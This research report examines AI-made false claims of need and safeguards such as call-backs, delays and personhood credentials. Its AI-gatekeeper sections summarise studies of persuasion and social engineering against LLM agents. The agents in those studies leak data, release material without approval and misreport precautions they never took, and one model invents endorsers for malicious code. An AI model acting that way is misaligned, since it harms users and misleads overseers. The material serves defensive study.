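*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which examines how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, argues that research on AI phone calls has mostly measured whether they succeed and neglected whether the voices seem authentic. This is a little unfair to the ViKing experiment, in which 68% of participants described the conversations as realistic after learning that the caller was a machine. However, they may have overstated the realism because they preferred to think that the machine that fooled them was a very good one.

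### When people know that a machine is asking

Experiments with robots show how people respond when they know that a machine is making the request. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Serena Booth and colleagues stationed a small wheeled robot outside a locked student dormitory at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 lone passers-by did so, compared with ten of 14 groups. When the robot posed as a food-delivery machine for an invented company, 16 of 21 lone passers-by let it in. Thirteen of the 15 people or groups who had thought that it might be carrying a bomb still opened the door.

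The delivery story gave people an ordinary reason for a robot to enter a dormitory, without making the robot more pitiable. This resembles the earlier finding that people gave a disabled stranger extra help when the disability explained the request. An AI that says it is acting for a blind customer would offer both an explanation and a reason for sympathy, but the dormitory experiment tested only the explanation.

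A plea from an obvious machine can also work. Aike Horstmann and colleagues, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot after spending time with it. For 43 of them, the robot begged to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and some may have wondered whether the plea was an instruction. But some said they felt sorry for it, although they knew it was a machine.

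Chatbots on the phone seem to lose much more compliance when people learn they aren't human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues describe sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled human sellers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, sales fell by about 80%. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. People have since become far more used to talking to AI, so the drop might be smaller today.

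Disclosing that an AI wrote a political argument has done little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by about ten percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the message made no significant difference to that shift, although nearly all of them believed the label.

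These results may differ because people judge arguments and requests for favours differently. A reader can judge an argument by its contents, whoever wrote it, but someone deciding whether to do a favour also wants to know who will benefit, and software doesn't have human needs such as paying rent or catching a train. Evidence that chatbots can change people's political opinions is therefore weak evidence that they could persuade an employee to reset a password. This explanation is tentative, because buying a financial product isn't a favour either, and people did favours for the robots knowing they were robots.

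If it is right, people who know they are dealing with an AI should disregard its claims about its own needs but still largely accept its claims about a user's needs. A useful experiment would have a caller that discloses it is an AI ask for the same exception with and without mentioning a disabled user. It should also have a human assistant make the same call, to show whether people give less weight to a need when software reports it.

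### What automation changes

Even if an AI persuades people no more often than a human fraudster does, it could make more frauds profitable by lowering the cost of each attempt. An attempt is profitable on average when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false claim of hardship succeeds once in 500 attempts and brings in $100 when it does, so each attempt earns 20 cents on average. A human fraudster who spends ten minutes on each attempt, and could earn $6 an hour elsewhere, gives up $1 to gain 20 cents. A better story that doubled the success rate would raise the gain to only 40 cents. Software that costs 5 cents per attempt would make an average profit of 15 cents per attempt with the original story. Over 100,000 attempts, it would deceive 200 people and make a profit of $15,000, even though 99.8% of the people it contacted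 would refuse or ignore it.

The human breaks even by succeeding once in 100 attempts, and the software by succeeding once in 2,000. A request that almost everyone refuses can therefore be worthwhile for the software even when it isn't for the human.

The real costs of AI-written emails are of the same order. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand, while their system did both for about four cents. They estimated that building such a system would cost $16,120 in labour and pay for itself after between 2,832 and 45,860 targets, depending on how often a click leads to money. But they took that rate from legitimate marketing because they had nothing better, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so their estimates are useful for comparing costs but not for forecasting criminal profits.

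AI can also cheaply write a different story for each person. In the German trial, the software took about 45 seconds to write a tailored email, at a cost of about three cents. But only about 6% of people with the most public information clicked, compared with about 12% of those with little or moderate amounts. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details that made the email personal. People with large public profiles may also be warier or receive more email.

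The effect of an AI's patience is harder to estimate. A human fraudster who spends a week being kind to one person has to give up other victims, whereas software can keep thousands of such conversations going at once. It can also wait to claim that it needs help until the other person regards it as a friend, and people have a much stronger reason to help with a friend's illness or unpaid bill than with a stranger's. In the texting experiment, many volunteers preferred the AI's company after a week, but the researchers required them to keep talking. Many real targets presumably stop replying on the first day.

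Criminals have not automated everything they could. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. All 34 who discussed the period since mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They explained that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Greenberg adds that some compounds also collect ransoms for releasing these workers. Gangs that rely on forced labour therefore save less by automating than the invented example suggests. Lone fraudsters who could never have run a call centre gain the most.

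## Can people, filters or AI gatekeepers recognise a false claim?

People, filters and AI gatekeepers usually can't recognise a false claim from the message alone. In the largest trials, phishing training made employees either slightly less or slightly more likely to click, even though phishing emails contain more clues than a false claim of need. AI systems that handle requests can also be manipulated, and one of the most resistant rejected nearly half of the genuine requests it received.

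### Why the message may contain no clue

Suppose two customers send a bank the same message, saying they are blind and need someone to read them a letter, and one of them is lying. An employee who relies only on the message can't tell which one, so has to treat them alike. Training that made the employee more suspicious would stop the liar only by turning away the blind customer too.

Phishing emails are easier to recognise than false claims of disability because they usually contain something false that the recipient can check, such as a sender's name that doesn't match the address or a link that leads somewhere other than the address shown. A false claim of blindness needs neither a link nor a forged address. An employee who receives one can still check the circumstances, such as whether the account's history mentions a sight impairment, and a liar may make a mistake when questioned. But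 a short written request contains little that the employee can check.

Knowing that an AI wrote a message does not establish whether its claim is true. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) describes JudgeGPT, a platform on which people rate separately whether a text is authentic and whether a human or a machine wrote it. Claims of need require the same two judgements, because an AI agent can pass on a true request from a blind user, and a person can lie without AI.

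### Trials of phishing training

Many companies show a training page to employees who fall for a simulated phishing email. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) tested this practice on 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Each employee received eight emails, and a randomly chosen half saw the training page if they fell for one. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% for the other half. One possible reason is that the training gave people false confidence that the company's security would protect them.

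Warnings worked much better. Employees who saw a warning above each simulated email clicked on about 3.5% of them, while those who saw no warning clicked on 10%. A detailed warning that listed the suspicious features worked no better than a short one. However, the company knew which emails were fake and put the warnings on those. An ordinary filter would have to identify the fake emails first, and a plain claim of need may contain nothing it can detect.

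*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed a similar trial with 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation in 2023. Across ten different emails, an average of about 12.0% of employees in the training groups clicked, compared with 13.8% in a group that received no training. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about holiday policy. None of the ten emails was about a stranger in need.

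More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. More careful people may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because finishing a plain page of advice brought no such benefit. They also found no link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual course and how likely they were to click.

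The small benefit of training may come mainly from reminding people that phishing exists. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller follow-up to the 15-month trial. According to Ho and colleagues, training helped a little in that study, but no more than emails warning employees of consequences if they failed again.

In the year-long European test by Tóth and colleagues, training was compulsory and successful attacks fell by half. This looks more encouraging, but they measured the fall from a January baseline, and nobody received the same email twice. If the later emails were less convincing, that could explain some of the fall. The gap between the password and holiday emails shows how large such an effect can be. Compulsory lessons may still work better than a page that people can close at once.

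Mindfulness training may prepare people for false claims of need better than training in rules, because such claims may show none of the usual warning signs. It encourages people to pause and think about a request instead of checking it against a list. Hydari and colleagues describe a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. Ten days after the training, people who had received mindfulness training were less likely to fall for an email asking for their university login than those who had received extra training in rules or none at all. However, someone who pauses still needs a way to find out whether the claim is true.

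### Warning people about a tactic in advance

In psychology, inoculation means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative tactic and explaining what is wrong with it before they meet the real thing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. *ShieldUp!* (2025), which describes a game that inoculates people against online scams, cites two studies with similar results for scams.

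*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a newer experiment, run in July 2026 with a planned sample of 750 people. Some learned about common strategies of misinformation, and others got no briefing. The main measure was the gap between how believable people found true claims and false ones. This is a good measure of judgement because the gap doesn't change if someone just becomes equally more doubtful of both kinds of claim.

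These results may not carry over to claims of need. True and false news stories differ in what they say, so people can learn to doubt the false ones more. If a true and a false claim of need use the same words, the measured gap between them is zero before and after training, and any added doubt affects honest people just as much.

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation, or teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance, made them better at spotting emotional manipulation. They became better at telling true from false only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy. An employee who learns that fraudsters sound distressed and hurried will notice the same signs in genuine callers.

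Most of this research also used posts and articles rather than conversations. *AI Watchdog* points out that nobody knows how well inoculation works in a conversation where helpful and manipulative remarks alternate. It cites a brain-imaging study in which people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted a task than one that appeared at a quieter moment. An alert that appears while a caller is talking interrupts a call-centre employee in the same way, so the employee may be more likely to disregard it.

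Ashraf cites work by NIST on labels that mark the origin of content as falsified or incomplete. People who saw such labels distrusted even authentic content more than people who saw no label did. A "possible synthetic voice" alert could similarly make bank staff distrust genuine customers who speak through a device.

### Detecting AI and harmful content

People are poor at recognising AI-generated media. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis that found they were right about 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if half the items were fake. That figure covers deepfakes in general, so people could be better or worse at recognising a fake voice on the telephone. Text may be no easier, since only one volunteer in the week-long texting experiment realised without help that a partner was an AI.

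Ashraf concludes that organisations should concentrate on how people decide what to do, not on whether they can spot a fake. He has an interest in that conclusion because he has developed a procedure for such decisions, but the case for it would hold even if detectors were perfect. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag every customer with ALS who speaks through a rebuilt version of their own voice, and a perfect detector of AI writing would flag someone who finds writing difficult and has a chatbot draft their emails. Both would miss a human fraudster. Systems that check for hesitation would flag many people who stammer, as STAMMA has warned.

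Filters that look for harmful content would probably miss a polite false claim, as they missed most of the friendly romance-scam conversations. A stricter filter would catch more false claims but also block more genuine messages. Lain and colleagues note that email filters are often set to be lenient for this reason.

Their company ran a stricter second check, but only on emails that employees had reported. Employees reported thousands of suspicious emails, including emails from hundreds of real phishing campaigns that nobody had seen before, and reports came in quickly enough to detect a new campaign within minutes. One report can protect everybody else who receives a similar email. A report would protect fewer people from an AI agent that writes a different story to each employee, unless the stories share something that software can match, such as a bank account or telephone number.

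### Persuading an AI gatekeeper

Many organisations now use AI systems to answer requests, so software may assess a false claim before a person sees it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on language models. In 126,000 conversations, they asked three models for help making restricted drugs, with and without one of seven techniques. The techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

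All seven techniques raised compliance. First getting the model to agree to a milder request raised it from 47% to 83%, and implying that time was running out raised it from 54% to 63%. Meincke and colleagues caution against ranking the techniques by these figures, because the effects depended heavily on the wording. They also chose drugs that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes didn't, so the increases are more informative than the overall compliance rates.

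The models sometimes identified the persuasion in their reasoning. The same techniques raised an older model's compliance by about 40 percentage points in an earlier study, but that study used a milder request, so the smaller effect on newer models doesn't prove that they are harder to persuade. Neither study tested an appeal to disability or hardship.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing claims of need. It gave 11 models control of a simulated user's payments, messages and accounts. Another model posed as someone the user might trust and used urgency, emotional pressure and authority to try to obtain money or private information. Some attacks progressed from small sums, such as parking money, to a large deposit for surgery. In Chinese, the attacks succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of tasks and against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 84.3%. In English, where GPT-6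 wasn't tested, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

Each attack combined several appeals, so the results don't show how much a story such as the surgery contributed. On average, the models verified only about one in seven of the claims that called for checking. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no way to check a claim, for example by calling a relative.

He and colleagues also sent the agents genuine requests from real contacts. The table compares these results with the attacks in Chinese.

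| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 55% |
| GLM-5 | 62% | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | None |
| Qwen3-8B after training against attacks | 39% | 5% |

The last column shows that much of GPT-5.4's resistance came from refusing requests in general, and the safety instructions made it refuse more than half of the genuine ones. GLM-5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B carried out every genuine request, but usually without checking it. The specially trained Qwen3-8B did better, completing 77.5% of the genuine requests after verifying them, because its training rewarded checking as well as resisting. In these tests a check always confirmed a genuine request, but a check would not confirm a genuine claim from someone whose disability appears in no record.

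Some agents also claimed to have taken precautions that they hadn't taken. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 unfounded claims about its own actions in the Chinese tests. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that said it had called the police when it hadn't. A manager who reads only an AI gatekeeper's messages could therefore wrongly believe that the gatekeeper had checked a claim.

### When the agent has the facts right

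An agent can judge the evidence correctly and still do something it has no permission to do. In Boots (2026), *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, prepared briefings with the help of other agents. One of those agents then pressed it to release a briefing without its user's approval. When that agent appealed to an earlier, more limited agreement, the model tried to release the briefing in 58 of 60 cases, compared with 26 of 60 without the appeal. Its conclusions about the facts were correct in both conditions.

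Without approval, the model tried to release the briefing every time, whether or not the other agent claimed authority, so the test could hardly have shown that the claim made a difference. In a separate test of defences, 47.5% of attacks led to an unauthorised attempt. Telling the model where each report came from raised that rate to 76%. Giving it verified records and instructions to check both the evidence and the permission cut the rate to 15%.

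Boots tested only one small model and didn't test claims of need, so its percentages are weak evidence of how a bank's system would behave. But the results suggest that an AI gatekeeper could correctly note that nobody has confirmed a caller's disability and then grant the exception anyway.

### Urgency and guilt

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher told an agent that time was running out, and it gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused a direct request for its owner's social security number, but when a researcher cited a deadline and then asked for the emails themselves, it passed on the number and bank details.

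Guilt also swayed an agent that had named several researchers in a public post without their consent. One of the researchers complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate until the agent had deleted their names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. The agent refused to delete its whole memory, and it agreed to stay on the server as soon as its owner told it to. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made the agent susceptible to this pressure.

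These are individual cases, and none was compared with a similar attempt that left out the urgency or guilt. The agents also followed strangers' instructions when a request looked harmless, so they might have complied without the deadlines.

In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to help, and one cited the message's urgency as a sign of manipulation. They then messaged the supposedly stolen account to ask who controlled it, and rejected every other proof the researcher offered. They were right that the email was false, but the same reasoning would have led them to refuse an owner who really had lost the account.

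The agents that resisted this email ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while those that gave in to deadlines and guilt ran on Kimi K2.5. The different outcomes could be due to the models as much as the appeals.

### Whether AI resists these appeals better than people

None of these studies made the same appeal to people and to AI systems, so they don't directly show which are easier to deceive. The success rates against AI agents overlap with those against people in the ViKing telephone experiment, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

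Persuasion also works on language models, although software has no obvious reason to find refusing awkward. Meincke and colleagues think this may be because the models learn from human writing and people then reward them for being polite and helpful.

An AI gatekeeper may also have no record that it has already refused someone. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent recognised that a researcher was pretending to be its owner and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the false identity. Repeated attempts can succeed even if the system rarely makes mistakes. If it wrongly grants 2% of false claims, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

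An AI gatekeeper is much easier to test than a human one. A bank could send its system the same request thousands of times, with and without a claim of disability, and measure whether the claim makes it more lenient, and by how much. Doing this with staff would be slow, and they would soon notice. The test wouldn't make the system any better at telling which claims are true.

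## Which safeguards work without judging the story?

A safeguard can stop a false claim of need even if nobody recognises it as false, as long as the safeguard relies on a record or channel the requester doesn't control. The simplest example is ringing a known number. The best evidence that such checks reduce fraud comes from Australian phone companies, though these are before-and-after figures, not experiments. Credentials that prove someone is human and rules against AI systems deceiving people offer less protection, because neither tests whether a claim is true.

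### Belief and exceptions

If a help desk resets a password whenever the technician believes the caller, more persuasive callers will get more resets. Requiring a code sent to the phone number on the employee's record stops a caller who doesn't have that phone, even if the technician believes the story.

This protection weakens quickly if staff can skip the check for people they believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check wrongly passes one impostor in 1,000, but staff waive it for 5% of impostors. About 5.1% will succeed. If a more convincing story doubles the waivers, about 10.1% will succeed. If nobody can waive the check, only 0.1% will succeed, however convincing their stories are.

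Staff sometimes skip checks, even compulsory ones. ACMA (2024), the Australian communications regulator, found that the phone company Telstra had failed to use the required identity checks in 168,000 high-risk interactions, including password resets, over about nine months. More than 7,000 of these involved customers whom Telstra had identified as being in vulnerable circumstances. The figures don't show whether sympathy contributed to the failures, and ACMA had no direct evidence that anyone lost money because of them.

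### A locked-out employee calls the help desk

A caller tells a hospital's help desk that she works in its finance office and can't receive login codes because her phone is broken. HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes real attacks that began this way. The caller gave the staff number and last four social security digits of the employee she was impersonating, and the help desk registered a new device to receive the codes. The attackers then used the employee's account to divert payments.

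The technician's check wasn't independent, because the caller had probably found those details online or in leaked data. Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025), guidance from Google's security consultancy on one group behind such calls, advises help desks not to rely on facts like these. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory on the same group, adds that the attackers often call several times. They learn which steps a reset requires, collect the details, and then ask for the reset. A safeguard therefore has to work even when the attacker knows what it is.

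HC3 recommends calling the employee's number on record. A claim that the phone is broken undermines this check, because it explains both why the caller can't log in and why the help desk can't reach that number. HC3 also warns that an impostor may claim to be too busy to take the call.

The help desk therefore needs a way to verify the caller that doesn't depend on the phone. It could contact the supervisor listed in the staff directory or, as some hospitals do, ask the employee to come to the desk in person. The supervisor can find the real employee at work and confirm that her phone is broken before the technician registers a new one. If the caller is an impostor, the supervisor will find that the employee's phone still works. The technician would hear the same story from an honest caller and an impostor, but doesn't have to decide whether to believe it.

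Other safeguards limit the damage if this one fails. The technician's software could require the supervisor's approval before registering a device. The hospital could email the employee about the change and wait a day before acting on any new bank details sent from her account.

### Calling back on a known number

*Domijn* (2026) tested whether callers could talk their way into accounts at companies that sell Dutch web addresses. The researchers registered addresses for an invented writer, then phoned to say that a password-reset email hadn't arrived. They offered only the writer's name, email address and web address, which an outsider could have found. None of the four help desks they called gave them access. Two asked for a copy of an identity card, one needed a customer number, and one told them to ring back from the phone number on record.

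The researchers avoided pressuring the staff and didn't send forged documents, so a determined criminal might have done better. One company would have accepted a copy of an identity card with everything except the name hidden, which doesn't sound hard to fake. None of the companies told the account holder that somebody had tried to get in.

Asking a caller to ring from the number on record is also weaker than ringing that number, because callers can falsify the number a phone displays. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) describes manual call-backs as slow and tedious, and proposes software that makes them automatically. The recipient's phone rings the displayed number and sends a random code, which should reach only the phone with that number. This would expose a false number but not a fraudster calling from a real one.

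A call-back also fails if a criminal has taken over the number, usually by persuading a phone company to move it. According to ACMA's *Telcos warned for failing to protect customers against identity theft* (2021), this once took only a name, address and date of birth in Australia. Since early 2020, companies have had to use stronger checks, such as multifactor or in-person identification, before accepting a number from a competitor. Some companies then found that fraudulent transfers had stopped, and others reported falls of more than 90%.

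In mid-2022, Australia extended such checks to other high-risk requests, such as moving a number to a new SIM card. Information Age reported that shop staff would have to ring the customer's number to confirm that the customer had the phone. ACMA's *Invitation to comment on variations to anti-fraud ID check rules* (2024) credits the rules with a fall of over 69% in reports of mobile number fraud between 2021 and 2023.

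This is decent evidence that replacing personal facts with independent checks reduces fraud, although the regulator is assessing its own rules and criminals may have switched to other kinds of fraud. Telstra's failures also happened during the second period, so the other companies' checks must have caused most of the reduction, or something else must also have reduced fraud. The earlier result is more convincing, because it is hard to think of another reason for fraudulent transfers to stop almost completely at some companies so soon after the rules changed.

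Even a good check can have a technical flaw. ACMA's *Compliance net tightens on mobile number fraud* (2026) describes how scammers exploited a weakness in the systems of another phone company, SpinTel, to obtain its verification codes. They took control of ten customers' numbers in early 2025, and the victims reported losses of more than A$45,000. Because the attack didn't depend on a convincing story, a more suspicious employee might not have stopped it.

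### Confirming through an account or a colleague

An organisation can also send its question to an email account it already has on record. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) shows how much can depend on that account. In 2022, researchers opened accounts on 71 websites and protected them with a second login step. They later told support staff that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They got back into 37 accounts, and in 26 of those cases, access to the account's email was enough.

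Four websites let the researchers in without any check. Ten others accepted facts about the account, and the researchers found that many of the facts websites asked for were public or easy to guess. The lost backpack is a claim of hardship, but the researchers didn't test requests without it, so they can't show whether it made staff more lenient. They also owned the accounts. A thief telling the same story would presumably have failed in most of those 26 cases without access to the owner's email, but succeeded with it.

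NIST recognises four general ways for people to recover an account:

- a recovery code that they saved earlier
- a new code sent to an address on record
- a code sent to a trusted person whom they chose in advance
- a repeat of the original identity check

All four safeguards compare the request with something that existed before the emergency. The trusted person may be the weakest point, because an AI agent imitating the account holder could use the same false claim of need to get the code from a friend instead of an employee.

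Confirmation through an app has a similar problem. The FBI and CISA describe attackers who sent employees one login prompt after another until someone pressed "Accept". HC3 and Mandiant recommend apps that use number matching, in which the employee enters a number shown on the login screen. An employee who only wants the prompts to stop can't approve the login by pressing a button, but an attacker could still read out the number by phone and ask the employee to enter it.

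### Second approvers and limits on staff

A second approver helps most when they know something the first doesn't. The hospital supervisor can look for the employee, but a manager who reads only the technician's note is judging the same story second-hand. If a caller could persuade each of two approvers 10% of the time, and the outcomes were independent, both would agree only 1% of the time. But a story that convinces one person is more likely to convince the other, so the true figure will be higher.

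The organisation also has to choose the approver. In the backpack experiment, two business websites asked the account's owner to approve the reset requested by a team member, but the same researcher held both roles and so approved their own request. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 invented people to endorse its malicious code. Those endorsements didn't count as approval, because the project's real maintainer still had to accept the change. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

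Limits on what front-line staff can grant provide such a barrier. At the web-address company, for example, the help desk could do nothing without a customer number, so even a sympathetic employee could not help. Mandiant recommends requiring several administrators to approve changes in the software that manages a company's devices. Many companies pay contractors to run their help desks. ACMA's *Customer identity authentication rules* make Australian phone companies responsible for making sure that any outsourced checks work.

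The same limits can protect an AI gatekeeper, as long as they are outside the model. A bank could let its chatbot propose a password reset but require separate software to confirm the customer's code before the reset goes through. A persuasive caller might convince the chatbot, but the software would check only the code. In the experiment by Boots, a small model judged the facts correctly but still tried to release a briefing without permission. A similar check would have stopped every attempt the user hadn't approved.

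### Delaying what can't be undone

A delay protects people only if someone who knows the truth hears about the request and can stop it. In the backpack experiment, three websites waited between 3 and 14 days before removing the second login step, and sent several warnings to the account's email address during that time. If an impostor had made the request, the real owner would have had time to object. NIST requires organisations to notify account holders of every recovery and to let them register at least two addresses for these notices, so that a thief who controls one can't easily hide the warning.

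Delays are particularly useful against claims of urgency, because a caller's deadline doesn't shorten a fixed waiting period. They work less well when the fraudster has deceived the account holder. Someone who believes a grandchild is in jail may still believe it the next day, although the wait gives them time to ring the grandchild.

The Star's *Singapore banks to impose 24-hour cooling-off period on suspicious transactions* (2025) reports that from October 2025, major banks in Singapore could hold or block transactions if they detected rapid withdrawals from an account. According to CNA, customers who realise they have been scammed can cancel the transaction during the 24 hours, after which the bank releases legitimate payments. The Association of Banks in Singapore (2025) acknowledged that customers making larger transactions might face delays.

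Scam losses then fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). But they had already fallen by 12.6% in the first half of 2025, before the holds began, and the police credit several other measures. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all cases. We would expect this difference if holding large withdrawals worked, but it is weak evidence because the other measures could have had the same effect.

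### Proving that someone is a person

If AI makes false claims easy to produce, websites could require each requester to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a credential that would prove this without revealing who the person is. An issuer, such as a government, would check that the applicant is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it. The issuer might use a passport or tax number for this check. The person would then keep the credential on a device.

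When a website requires proof, the device would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website could confirm that the visitor holds a valid credential, but not which one. It could also recognise a credential already used there, and so limit each person to one account. Neither the issuer nor other websites could track the person's activity. Adler and colleagues argued that AI couldn't obtain these credentials by itself because it couldn't pass as a person offline or forge the cryptography.

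Credentials would mainly limit the number of attempts. In the invented example from earlier, software spent 5 cents on each false claim of hardship and took in 20 cents on average. Suppose it also had to rent somebody's credential for $1. If a website allowed 50 requests per credential, the rental would add 2 cents to the cost of each attempt, and the fraud would still pay. If it allowed only five, the rental would add 20 cents, and each attempt would lose money on average.

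People could rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect that without limits on use, "authentication farms" would emerge, where people prove they are human and then hand their accounts to AI. CAPTCHA-solving services already do something similar for a fraction of a cent per puzzle. Requiring people to renew their credentials regularly would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it.

A credential also can't show that a claim of need is true. A human fraudster could use their own credential and then lie about being blind, while an honest blind person might send an AI agent to make the request. Adler and colleagues suggest such an agent could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person. A bank would still need to know whether that person was its customer and had authorised the agent.

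### Rules for the AI and its users

AI developers can try to stop their models from making false claims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Some of OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product with the model, then those of the product's user. A criminal who builds a scam service counts as a business in this ranking, so a rule against deception will restrain that criminal only if businesses can't override it.

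OpenAI says in its Model Spec that it will not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, but it acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow the spec. Models can fall far short of expectations. In disclosure tests by Gressel and colleagues, none admitted to being an AI in the first round. Some newer models did so when told that the deception was unethical, so training can probably help.

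An explicit prohibition also helps. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering, partly because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In the later replays, telling Mythos 5 not to attack usually stopped it. The instruction still failed far too often for a bank to rely on, but it made a large improvement and takes almost no effort to add.

These rules should help most when nobody intends harm, as when an agent doing an ordinary task reaches a CAPTCHA and is about to invent an excuse. They do little against a criminal who downloads a model and removes its restrictions. The German phishing trial used free models on the researchers' own hardware, where no developer could monitor or block them.

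Disclosure laws have a similar limit. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty was set to begin on 2 August 2026. California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it doesn't seem to cover a call asking a help desk for a new password.

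Disclosure laws may reduce deception by legitimate companies, but fraudsters are unlikely to obey them. Knowing that a caller is a machine can change how people respond, as the sharp fall in the chatbot's telephone sales showed. Even so, an AI agent can disclose that it is an AI and still falsely claim to be calling for a deaf customer.

The table compares the safeguards when an AI makes the request.

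| Safeguard | What it relies on | Does it work against AI? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a known number | The real person having that phone | Yes | Someone takes over the number, or staff accept an excuse for not calling |
| Confirming through an account or colleague | A contact on record | Yes, if the AI can't control or imitate the contact | Someone breaks into the account or deceives the colleague |
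| Second approver | Another person's own knowledge | Partly | Both people believe the same story, or the requester supplies the approver |
| Delay with a warning | Someone noticing and objecting | Yes | The warning goes unread, or the victim still believes the story |
| Limits on staff or chatbots | Software that blocks the action | Yes | Somebody with more authority makes an exception |
| Personhood credential | One credential per person from each issuer | It limits the number of attempts | People lie themselves or lend their credentials to AI |
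| Developers' honesty rules | The model obeying them | Only for some models | Instructions override them, or criminals use unrestricted models |
| Disclosure laws | Companies obeying the law | Only for lawful users | Fraudsters ignore them, or an AI discloses what it is and lies about the need |

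## What do abuse and checking cost people whose needs are real?

False claims harm disabled people in two ways: they lead others to distrust honest requests, and they prompt organisations to introduce checks that require time, money and sometimes abilities that the person doesn't have. In the clearest example, fraud on an American phone service for deaf people became so common that businesses refused genuine callers. Elsewhere, there is little reliable data on how often people fake a disability, and even less on how many honest people give up asking.

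### Fraud on a phone service for deaf people

A deaf person can phone a shop through a relay service, typing to an operator who reads the words aloud and types back the reply. In the United States, a federal fund pays companies to provide these calls. According to an order in the Federal Register (2012), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was already worried in 2006 about IP Relay, an internet version of the service, because people with no disability were using it to order goods with stolen or fake credit cards.

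Relay calls suited fraudsters because shops heard only the operator's voice. The operator could more easily notice something odd, but the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks To Refresh the Record Regarding Misuse* (2012) explains that the agency treats operators as "transparent conduits" and protects the confidentiality of calls. This gives deaf people much the same privacy as other callers. That year the agency was still asking whether operators should be allowed to end calls they believed were fraudulent.

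In 2008 the FCC made relay users register for a phone number and told relay companies to check each person's name and address, for example by posting a card for the user to return or looking at identification on camera. Users also had to declare that they had a medically recognised hearing or speech disability. But consumer groups feared that deaf people would lose their service during the change, so companies had to let new users make calls before the checks were complete. Fraudsters used this exception to keep calling for long periods on temporary numbers.

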